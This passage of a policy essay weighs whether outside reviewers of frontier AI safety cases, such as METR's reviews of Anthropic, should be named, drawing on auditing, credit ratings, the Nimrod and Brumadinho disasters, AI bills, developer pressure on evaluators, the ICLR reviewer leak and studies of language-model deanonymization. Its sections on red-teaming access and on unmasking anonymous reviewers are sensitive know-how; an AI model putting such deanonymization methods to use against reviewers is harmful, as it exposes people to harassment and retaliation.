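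A later study, *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021), covers up to three years after the rule. It reports higher fees and some signs of better audits among American companies, but no significant effect when it used British companies for comparison. One of its measures, how often companies correct their published accounts, is hard to interpret because more corrections could mean that auditors made more mistakes or that they found more of them.

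The British and American findings could differ for several reasons. American partners do not sign, and investors have to look up their names. The partners also faced more pressure before the rule, because the PCAOB inspects their work and can punish them personally, and because American investors bring more lawsuits. Naming them publicly may therefore have added less. The British improvement may also not have been real. Cunningham and colleagues mention that researchers found no substantial change in audit quality when the Netherlands introduced signatures.

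*The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment that separated the effects of naming and signing more clearly. In a simulated audit market, some participants were identified, some were identified and signed, and others were not identified and did not sign. Disclosing identities reduced misreporting, and adding a signature reduced it further. The effects came mainly from participants who were more sensitive to social norms. If that holds outside the laboratory, signatures will least influence people who care least about what others expect of them.

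METR's reviewers are probably more like American audit partners than like participants in an experiment, because they already answer to managers and colleagues. But no body like the PCAOB oversees METR, so signing might do more to make its reviewers careful than Form AP did for American partners.

Naming one person could also weaken the checks inside a team. Basu and Shekhar (2019) built a mathematical model of an audit firm whose partners can monitor one another. When investors see only the firm's name, one partner's failure hurts all of them, so each has a reason to watch the others. When investors can see which partner was responsible, each partner has more reason to do good work but less reason to check a colleague's. Under some conditions the loss of monitoring outweighs the extra effort, and audits get worse. METR could reduce this risk by naming everyone who checked a review as well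 as its main authors.

### More caution, but less information

People who fear blame for missing a problem may report more problems without getting better at finding them. Abbott, Boland and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting*, studied going-concern warnings, in which an auditor expresses doubt that a company can stay in business. After Form AP began, auditors issued more of these warnings, and more of them turned out to be false alarms. A false alarm can harm a company, because banks may refuse to lend to it.

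Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, offer a stronger test of liability. Before the financial crisis, they gave top grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later defaulted. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which made it easier for investors to sue agencies that knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate what they rated.

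Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, examined corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012. After the act, the odds that an agency would rate a bond as junk were 1.19 times as high as before, other things being equal. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in a company's bond price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the average fall in its share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%.

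Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. An agency that gives a good rating to a borrower who then defaults can expect lawsuits, but hardly anyone sues over a rating that was too harsh. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and Standard & Poor's therefore had more future business to lose. In those industries, the odds of a false warning were 8.21 times as high as before the act.

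The false-warning figures exaggerate the loss of accuracy. The study counts a speculative rating as a false warning if the bond doesn't default within a year, and most speculative bonds don't, even when the agency has judged the risk correctly. Under this definition, a general shift towards lower ratings will produce more false warnings. The weaker price reactions are better evidence that ratings became less informative to investors. The study also compares periods before and after a deep recession. The researchers tried to control for that, but they had no comparable group of agencies not covered by the act.

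For AI, the value of extra caution depends on how many real flaws it catches. In an invented example, 10 of 100 safety cases have a serious flaw. A reviewer with no special fear of liability flags 6 of the flawed cases and 9 of the sound ones, so 40% of the warnings are right. A reviewer who fears liability flags 8 of the flawed cases and 40 of the sound ones, so only 17% are right. The fearful reviewer catches 2 more flaws but raises 31 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed flaw is more than 15.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

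A missed flaw in a frontier safety case could easily be that bad. But the calculation assumes that the developer takes every warning seriously, and evidence from the bond market suggests that people stop doing so when warnings become routine. A developer that expects its reviewers to object to everything will come to treat their objections as a legal formality.

### When the rating agencies refused

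Dodd-Frank also repealed a rule that had protected the rating agencies from Section 11. After that, an issuer that put a rating in its registration statement needed the agency's consent to be named as an expert. An agency that consented would be liable if the rating was misleading, and the agencies refused to consent.

This caused an immediate problem for bonds backed by car loans and similar debts, because SEC rules required an issuer to disclose the rating if the sale depended on it. According to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*, a sale by Ford's finance company collapsed when Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from offering documents. Within days, the SEC's staff said they would not recommend action against such issuers for leaving the ratings out, which let Ford go ahead.

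The relief was supposed to last six months, but in November 2010 the staff extended it "pending further notice". The SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) explains that the agencies were still unwilling to consent and that, without the relief, these bonds could not be sold in registered offerings. The relief was still in place more than eleven years later, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022). The letter's ten signatories complained that the relief defied Congress's clear intent.

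The agencies refused to consent to being named because consent would have made them liable. They weren't trying to stay anonymous, since Moody's was already well known for rating bonds and wanted to be. They got their way because issuers could not easily replace them.

Frontier AI has even fewer qualified reviewers. If a law made METR liable for every mistaken judgment, METR might decline to review anything. The reviews would then stop if they were voluntary. If the law required a review before release, the government would have to choose between blocking new models and waiving the rule, as the SEC did. A reviewer with modest assets has particularly good reason to refuse, since one large claim could bankrupt it.

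### Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a hot pipe. The safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 should have identified the danger.

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published the Nimrod Review in October 2009. He found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

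The Ministry of Defence had hired another company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ failed to read BAE's reports and sent an inadequately briefed person to the meeting where the ministry was to accept the work. QinetiQ later signed off the safety case anyway.

Haddon-Cave criticised BAE, QinetiQ and the ministry, as well as ten individuals by name: five from the military and the ministry, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. He criticised individuals by name only when he thought their conduct had fallen well below what their positions required.

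These people's colleagues and clients already knew who they were before the crash. The military also gave named officers formal responsibility for airworthiness, but in practice much of the work on the safety case passed down to a less experienced safety manager. Internal approval and formal responsibility did not get QinetiQ to read the reports. Public naming might have, but nobody in 2004 had much reason to expect it, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have.

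Afterwards, the ministry set up a Military Aviation Authority and made certain senior commanders, called duty holders, personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft they operate. This puts the heaviest personal responsibility on people who can ground an aircraft. In AI, their counterpart would be the executive who decides to release a model, since an outside reviewer can only advise.

### Brumadinho

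In January 2019, a waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. In June and September 2018, engineers at the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had signed declarations that the dam was stable. Without such a declaration, Vale would have had to stop work at the site.

In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, one of the engineers expected the dam to fall short of a safety factor of 1.3 (roughly the ratio of its strength to the load on it) and wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign. The engineer also predicted that Vale would press them on whether they would sign. The calculated factor was 1.09, and they signed. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale had turned to TÜV SÜD after another firm, Tractebel, refused to certify the dam.

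The engineers had personally signed the declarations and could be prosecuted if these were false. The email suggests that the signature made the writer hesitate. But the signature did not overcome the pressure from a client that chose and paid the certifier and had already shown it could find another.

In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and 5 from TÜV SÜD. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says the declarations complied with Brazilian rules. The case later moved to the federal courts, which scheduled hearings from February 2026 into 2027. No court had convicted anyone by the time those hearings were due to start. Relatives of the dead and the town have also sued TÜV SÜD's parent company in Germany, where the size of the firm matters more than who signed. Reviewers can easily discount a punishment that takes most of a decade to arrive when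 a client wants an answer this month.

Engineers behaved differently once the danger to them seemed immediate. Brazilian police arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers within days of the collapse. That spring, Vale failed to renew stability declarations for 17 of its dams and dikes, as auditors became stricter. Some of those structures were probably dangerous, but others may have lost their declarations because of the same defensive caution that affected the corporate bonds. Inquiries also tend to examine the signatures that failed, because when an engineer prevents a collapse by refusing to sign, there is no disaster to investigate.

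### Signatures and liability in AI bills

California came close to requiring a personal signature on AI audits. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and assessed whether the developer was complying with the act and following its own safety protocol. The final text required "the signature of the lead auditor" certifying the results. Developers would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report and give the state's attorney general the full version on request. They could have redacted the report only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, so the lead auditor's name would probably have been public.

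The bill forbade auditors to knowingly make a material misrepresentation in the report. For other breaches of their duties, they would have faced fines only if they acted intentionally or with reckless disregard. The maximum fine was $50,000 for a first violation and could reach a total of $10 million for related ones. An auditor who made an honest mistake would not have owed a fine, but one who signed without reading the evidence, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod, might well have counted as reckless.

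This seems a sensible limit, because it punishes the failures reviewers can most easily avoid without holding them liable for every judgment that turns out badly, which the rating agencies feared. The bill would still have let the developer choose its auditor, and the auditor's signature would have covered compliance with the act, which is narrower than a statement that the model was safe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for reasons unrelated to auditors, mainly that it targeted the largest models regardless of how people used them.

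Later proposals focus on organisations. In the most common design, the state decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* surveys these proposals. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier that reports to federal overseers. A Connecticut law enacted in 2026 sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers. Under schemes like these, the threat of losing its licence could make a verifier more careful even if no individual signs the review.

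Some of the proposals also offer developers a legal safe harbour. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from certain lawsuits if they met a private body's standards, but it failed in the 2026 session. In Connecticut, certification would help a developer in court without fully protecting it.

Safe harbours make a certificate very valuable to the developer, as the stability declaration was to Vale, which increases the pressure on the verifier to approve. They also limit victims' right to sue the developer, so victims may get no compensation if the certificate is wrong. A lawmaker offering a safe harbour could withhold it when the developer misled the verifier, and could have the regulator assign the verifier.

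AI Frontiers objects to most of these schemes because developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a direct reason to examine the developer's safety case closely or hire someone who can. The insurer has this incentive whether or not it publishes its assessor's name.

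Insurance works best when losses are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay. An insurer whose policy covers up to $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. The worst outcomes that frontier safety cases address would cause losses far larger than any insurer could pay, and insurers have no record of past losses from which to calculate a premium. An insurer's willingness to cover those risks would therefore give the public only weak evidence that the safety case was sound.

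## Whether anonymity protects reviewers from retaliation and loss of access

Frontier AI developers can end reviewers' access or sue them. Strangers can harass or bribe reviewers, and spies may want the secrets they have seen. Withholding reviewers' names from the public protects them only from people who don't already know who they are, and the developer nearly always knows.

There seems to be no public report of a developer punishing an outside reviewer for a conclusion about a safety case. The closest documented incidents either affected people other than outside reviewers or fell short of punishment.

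| Event | Who acted | Who felt the effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended accounts, reported in 2024 | Several developers | Independent testers of released models | One case in detail, the rest without names |
| Subpoenas, 2025 | OpenAI | Nonprofits that had criticised it | Certain, but the motive is in dispute |
| Short testing windows, 2025 | OpenAI | Its testers | Good, but nothing suggests punishment |
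| Demands to control publication, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators | Two unnamed sources; Anthropic disputes part of it |
| Threats and bribes after a leak, 2025 | Mostly strangers | Reviewers for an AI conference | The organisers confirmed it but gave no totals |

### What a developer can take away

Reviewers depend on access to models and internal evidence, and a developer can usually withdraw it. METR says that any company in the early 2026 pilot assessment of four companies could have left partway through for any reason, so a company could have left because it disliked where the work was heading.

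Some evaluators also depend on the developer for money. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture to embed evaluators within Anthropic. Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

A developer can offer jobs too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR that autumn was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR used a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, but had to state only whether its staff worked for the developer at the same time, and the truthful answer was no. Bak-Coleman also argues that the Forum's standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Withholding a reviewer's name from the public doesn't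 reduce either influence.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also privately sought significant control over what reviewers publish, according to two people who spoke anonymously for Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that reviewers would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. In public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed.

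Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both companies insisted on strict control until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reviews and approves reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. New firms, which are the least able to survive losing a client, therefore have the weakest protection.

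Withholding a reviewer's name from the public can still help them get work with other developers, who might otherwise avoid hiring someone who wrote a harsh review. But this protection may not last if evaluators embedded at one lab are barred from working at another at the same time, an idea raised in the talks that Reuters describes. Somebody would have to check who was working where, so the labs might learn the names even if the public never did.

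Contracts can restrict a developer more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. These terms protect the report, but they don't oblige OpenAI to invite Apollo back.

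A legal right of access would protect reviewers more. In an April comment on draft EU rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a provision that would give the European Commission access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything a developer's own employees can use. A developer could not withdraw this access over a finding it disliked. However, the right would belong to the Commission, so it would help an outside evaluator only if the Commission chose that evaluator.

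### Why punishment could go unnoticed

If a developer doesn't hire a reviewer again, the reviewer can't tell whether the reason was their last report or the developer's budget. A confidentiality agreement may prevent the reviewer from describing a dispute in detail. An evaluator that hopes to work for other developers also has a commercial reason not to complain.

Developers may also have had little to punish so far. METR has criticised Anthropic's arguments at length but has agreed each time that the overall risk was low. No outside reviewer seems to have publicly called a frontier model too dangerous to release when its developer wanted to release it, so we don't know how a developer would treat a reviewer who did.

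METR's experience is mildly reassuring. In May 2026 it publicly criticized Anthropic's staff survey in detail, and by October Anthropic had given it much deeper access than before. This may be partly because Anthropic has said publicly that METR reviews its work, so people would notice if it dropped METR after a damning report.

That protection exists because the public knows the organisation's name, and individual reviewers mostly lack this protection. If a developer quietly asked an evaluator to remove a troublesome reviewer from the team, outsiders who never knew that person was on it wouldn't notice. Publishing a reviewer's name may therefore protect them from the developer slightly better than hiding it.

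### Suspended accounts and the proposed safe harbour

People who test released models without an invitation have reported more loss of access. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withhold most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether a company objected to someone's findings or an automatic filter flagged their requests for forbidden material.

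The paper gives more detail on the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its 23 authors. He and Gary Marcus had shown that Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account they used, without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions soon added up to hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

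A company can suspend an account for what the account does, without knowing the tester's name. A false name might let a banned tester use a new account, at least until the company identifies them by their payment card.

Testers also worry about lawsuits. The NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, lists copyright and contract claims against researchers among the main risks of outside access. Longpre and colleagues add US laws against unauthorised computer access and against bypassing technical locks, and say the first has already been used against security researchers. No AI developer seems to have sued a safety researcher, but when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

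Fear of retaliation seems to affect what testers study and share. Some told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder topics to avoid trouble, or shared findings only with a few people they worked with. This evidence comes from informal conversations that Longpre and colleagues had with each other and with people they know. They note that it omits anyone who was too worried to start testing.

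They propose two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and the company would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend accounts for such research. It is hard to tell researchers from criminals, since both may ask a model for the same dangerous things. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and answer for any misuse of the access they hand out. There could also be an appeals process in which the company has to explain its decisions.

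The first solution could keep a tester's name from the developer while someone responsible still knows it. Current safety reviews lack this part of confidential registration. One precedent comes from social media research, where the University of Michigan acted as the intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer offering comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise, among other things, not to take legal action and to support researchers whom third parties pursue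 over authorised work.

A safe harbour does little to protect someone reviewing a confidential safety case. METR's reviewers work under an agreement with the developer and are unlikely to have their accounts suspended for asking a forbidden question. They have more reason to worry that the developer won't invite them back, and a safe harbour doesn't guarantee future invitations.

### Subpoenas and short testing windows

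By October 2025, OpenAI had sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The recipients called the demands too broad and thought OpenAI wanted to intimidate them.

One recipient was Encode, a group that had supported California's SB 53 and criticised OpenAI's plans to restructure. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. In an account reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says that a sheriff's deputy came to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner, and that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53.

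OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the subpoenas were part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk and were meant to find out whether the groups had ties to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports his view that sending a sheriff's deputy is standard procedure. Nobody disputes that OpenAI sent the subpoenas, but it is much harder to establish whether the company meant to frighten critics. A company can have a legitimate legal question and still benefit if its subpoenas frighten critics.

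The recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas were campaigners who had taken public positions, so their experience is only indirect evidence of what might happen to METR. But OpenAI addressed one of the subpoenas to an individual, which weakens the argument that if only the organisation is named, its managers and lawyers will handle the pressure instead of individual reviewers. A court can also order an evaluator or a registry to reveal who wrote an unsigned review, if the name is relevant to a case.

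Short testing deadlines are well documented, but they are weak evidence of retaliation. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. The short deadlines applied to both groups, and the most likely cause was competition to release models quickly. Testers who run out of time will miss flaws whether they are named or anonymous.

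### The ICLR leak

The best evidence about strangers comes from an accidental leak of names at ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. ICLR uses a website called OpenReview, where reviewers post unsigned reviews of papers by unnamed authors. On the morning of November 27, 2025, the conference's organisers learned of a bug that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior researchers who weigh up the reviews). OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour later.

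An hour later, the organisers heard that somebody had already copied the data and was passing it round. According to ICLR (2025), the data covered more than ten thousand papers, 45% of the conference's total. Early the next morning, the organisers found a user posting public comments that identified the reviewers of 600 papers. They had the comments deleted, and OpenReview blocked the user.

Some authors and reviewers apparently tried to collude immediately, and third parties harassed or intimidated multiple reviewers or offered them bribes. The organisers have not said how many reviewers were targeted or how large the bribes were. In a later retrospective, ICLR wrote that reviewers felt pressured to change their scores and that many of the cases originated outside the ICLR community.

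This happened during the discussion period, when authors answer their reviews and reviewers can still revise their scores. The flaw had existed since that period began about three weeks earlier, and people had reportedly exploited it as early as November 11, so the organisers could not tell which changes were honest. They froze the discussion, returned every review and score to how it stood before the discussion, and gave each paper a new area chair whose name had not leaked. The new area chairs read the discussion and tried to work out where it would have led.

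Afterwards, the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptances looked much as it had in earlier years, which ICLR took as a sign that the repair had worked. This is somewhat reassuring, but a few authors could still have gained from threats or bribes without noticeably changing the overall pattern.

The episode is good evidence that revealing reviewers' names while they can still change a decision encourages people to pressure them. It is much weaker evidence against publishing names with a finished review. By then a bribe can't change the score, though a stranger can still retaliate. The leak was also sudden and revealed authors and reviewers to each other, which made it easy for them to strike deals. When the BMJ named its reviewers as a policy, it received one report of harm in nearly five years.

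A safety review has a similar vulnerable period, such as the two months in which Anthropic and METR exchanged drafts in 2025. Investors as well as rivals would have an interest in the verdict, since developers were seeking trillion-dollar valuations, according to Reuters. A trader who learned of a damning review early could make money from it without altering the review. This is a good reason to keep reviewers' names secret until the verdict is final. METR's later practice of publishing its original review beside the revised one also helps, much as having the pre-discussion scores helped ICLR.

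In response to the leak, NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* promised the maximum penalty for harassment, retaliation or publishing private details, and the ACL, which runs the main conferences on language technology, warned of bans lasting several years. Such threats deter researchers who want to publish at these conferences, but not outsiders, who were behind many of the ICLR cases. An angry stranger who reads a safety review would be equally hard to discipline.

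Even a confidential register of safety reviewers could leak. Less than two months after the OpenReview bug, *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026) disclosed a vulnerability in HotCRP, another widely used reviewing system. But a register of a few dozen names would be easier to protect than a website with thousands of users, because it could be kept offline.

### Spies and thieves

There seems to be no public case of a spy targeting a safety reviewer, though successful spying would not become public. Withholding the reviewer's name gives a small amount of protection, which matters most while the reviewer still has a company laptop and a working login. After that access ends, a spy can get only what the reviewer remembers or has kept.

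The developers seem more worried about the reviewers than about people who might approach the reviewers. Reuters reported that the measures they discussed included having their own employees watch embedded teams at work. Anonymity could even make it harder to catch a reviewer who took secrets to a rival, because colleagues there might not know where the reviewer had been working.

### How quickly a small pool shrinks

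Readers may be able to guess who wrote an unsigned review from the information in it. Suppose 40 people in the world are qualified to review a developer's safety case about automated research. If the published review states that the reviewer has no financial or family ties to the developer and doesn't work for a competitor, readers could rule out some of the 40.

- 12 of the 40 own shares in the developer or have a partner or relative who works there, which leaves 28.
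- 11 of those work for competitors, which leaves 17.
- 12 of those specialise in biological weapons or cyberattacks instead of automated research, which leaves 5.

A random guess is now right 20% of the time, up from 2.5%. Further clues count for more in a small group. Suppose the review contains an unusual phrase that one of the five is four times as likely to use in a review as any of the others. The chance that this person wrote it rises to 4 in 8, or 50%. With all 40 people as candidates, the same phrase would have raised the chance to only 4 in 43, or about 9%.

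The statements that help readers trust an unnamed reviewer also help them identify the reviewer. If those statements narrow the candidates to five people, the other four are also at risk, because a stranger who wants revenge may pick the wrong one and a cautious employer might avoid all five.

The pool of possible reviewers can be just as small in real cases. Six people at METR have employee-like access to Anthropic. If METR publishes an unsigned review based on that access, anyone who knows the team can narrow the reviewer down to about six people without reading it. Conversations between colleagues or a change to someone's online profile could then reveal which of them it was.

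### Identifying a writer from the text

Language models have made it easy to work out who wrote an unsigned text. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tested this on peer review in October. At many conferences, reviewers have also submitted their own papers, so an unsigned review and a paper by the same person may both be public. An attacker who can match the two knows that the reviewer is one of the paper's authors, whose names often become public later.

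Wang and Luo used 298 signed reviews from F1000, a publishing platform, so that they could check their answers. They removed the names and other obvious clues. For each review, they assembled a list of papers on related topics, typically about 414, one of which the reviewer had written. Each paper came with its author's replies to reviewers.

Their method, ECHO, first scores every paper on how closely it resembles the review in subject matter and writing style. Before comparing style, it masks much of the technical vocabulary, so that people who work on the same problem don't seem to write alike just because they use the same terms. A language model then compares the review with each of the 20 highest-scoring papers and rates how likely it is that the same person wrote both. The final ranking combines the two scores.

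| Method | Right paper ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| ECHO with a cheap model (GPT-6 Luna) | 34.6% | 54.0% | 63.4% |
| ECHO with a stronger model (GPT-6 Astra) | 56.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| ECHO with GPT-6 Luna, after an AI lightly edited the reviews | 22.1% | 42.3% | 56.7% |
| ECHO with GPT-6 Luna, after an AI heavily rewrote the reviews | 20.5% | 40.3% | 49.7% |

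The cheap version cost $2.74 for all 298 reviews, and the stronger one cost $143. Both are limited by the first stage, which put the right paper among the 20 candidates only 67.4% of the time. Wang and Luo also had GPT-6 Astra read every candidate for 20 of the reviews, and it ranked the right paper in the top ten for 19 of them. This cost $228.

Having an AI rewrite a review only partly hides who wrote it. Heavy rewriting removed more than half of the information that ECHO got from style but almost none of what it got from content. Reviewers reveal who they are through the methods they mention and the assumptions they question, and rewriting can't remove these without changing what the review says.

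The exact figures may not apply in other settings. A big conference has thousands of candidate papers instead of about 414, and its authors usually reply to reviewers as a team, which mixes their writing styles. The F1000 reviewers also knew their names would appear, so they had no reason to disguise their writing.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the names and links, then had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues say these users were easier to find than most people who post under a false name, since they had never tried to hide.

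A second test used people who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of them who had discussed their past research. They judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, but they could not fully verify these matches.

Nobody seems to have tried these methods on safety reviews. The task would be easier in some ways, because an attacker might start with five or six candidates instead of 414, and evaluators tend to write a lot in public under their own names. But it would also be harder, because several people at METR may draft and edit a review before Anthropic comments on it, so the style may not belong to any one person. An attacker might then identify whoever wrote the most sentences rather than the person who made the crucial judgment.

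A published review stays online, so later models can analyse it again for clues to who wrote it. Leaving a name off the review therefore can't reliably protect a reviewer who would be in danger if anyone ever learned it. Keeping the name secret until publication is much more realistic, because during the review outsiders have no text to analyse and would have to rely on gossip, a leak or a guess about who was on the team.

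## Whether readers can check the independence of an unnamed reviewer

Readers of an anonymous review depend on someone else to check that its writers are independent. For reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, they depend mainly on Anthropic. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and should know how such tests can mislead. They also need reputational or other incentives to be candid. The policy rules out, for example, a team that relies on Anthropic and its competitors for all its income and standing.

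The criteria on conflicts of interest are more specific. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the individuals who conduct the review, nor anyone above them in the reporting chain may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at Anthropic. It makes sense to include superiors, because a director who owned Anthropic shares could tone down a verdict that someone else wrote.

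Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and since April 2026 it has also needed the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which should make them a better check than the company's managers, but the Trust is still part of the company's governance. The policy does not specify whether the Trust sees the names of individual reviewers or approves only the organisation. It also doesn't require Anthropic to publish how it checked for conflicts of interest or what it found.

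### What an outsider can check

METR attributes its review of Anthropic's February section on automated research only to "a small team within METR". Readers can judge METR's general expertise from its publications, but they can't tell whether the right people worked on this review except where METR tells them. METR did write that it lacked the relevant expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, and that it had not reviewed the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

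Readers can also learn something about METR's incentives. METR says that it is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. So losing Anthropic's cooperation would not bankrupt METR, but METR would lose much of what it reviews.

Readers have to trust METR and Anthropic on whether the individual reviewers are independent. METR lists its staff on its website, but nobody publishes the staff's shareholdings or family ties.

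| Criterion | What an outsider can check from the organisation's name | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Publications and staff list | Who worked on this review |
| Incentive to be candid | Declared funding | Whether managers fear losing access |
| No financial interest: organisation | Its own statements and, for a US nonprofit, its tax filings | Holdings that these do not itemise |
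| No financial interest: reviewers | Nothing | Everything |
| No financial interest: superiors | Who the senior managers are | What they own |
| No close personal ties | Almost nothing | Almost everything |
| Approval by the Trust | That the policy requires it | What the Trust saw and asked |

Publishing the reviewers' names would still leave gaps in this table, because shareholdings and romantic relationships are usually private even when the person is known. Readers would mostly learn about a reviewer's career, and the policy's list of minimum requirements doesn't mention past jobs. A reviewer who left Anthropic last year and sold all their shares would apparently meet the minimum, although Anthropic could still treat the old job as a conflict. Readers who knew the name could quickly find the job and judge for themselves. Also, someone who knows of a hidden tie can report it only if they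 know who did the review.

How much publishing names adds depends on how good the private check is. As an invented example, suppose a review involves three reviewers and two superiors, each with a 5% chance of having a tie that breaks the rules. The chance that at least one has such a tie is about 23%. If the private check catches four ties in five, the chance that one gets through falls to about 5%. If outsiders who know the names then catch half of the rest, it falls to about 2.5%. But if the private check catches only one tie in five, the chance is about 18% without names and 10% with them. Names therefore matter most when the private check is poor, and readers of an unsigned review cannot know how good that check was.

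### What auditors and evaluators promise to disclose

Brundage and colleagues would set looser rules than Anthropic on who may take part and stricter rules on what the public must be told. They would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the audited company, but other team members could own shares if they disclosed them. Many experts on frontier AI hold such shares, so a complete ban might leave too few people to do the work. Similarly, recent employees of a developer could answer a narrow technical question as subcontractors instead of leading the audit.

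The lead auditor might then simply present work done by a subcontractor who has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. They cite evidence from financial auditing, but that evidence is more mixed than they imply. They leave other cases open, such as an auditor who owns an index fund that includes the developer.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client. An AI evaluator that divided its work equally among five frontier developers would get 20% from each, and they accept that AI may need a higher limit.

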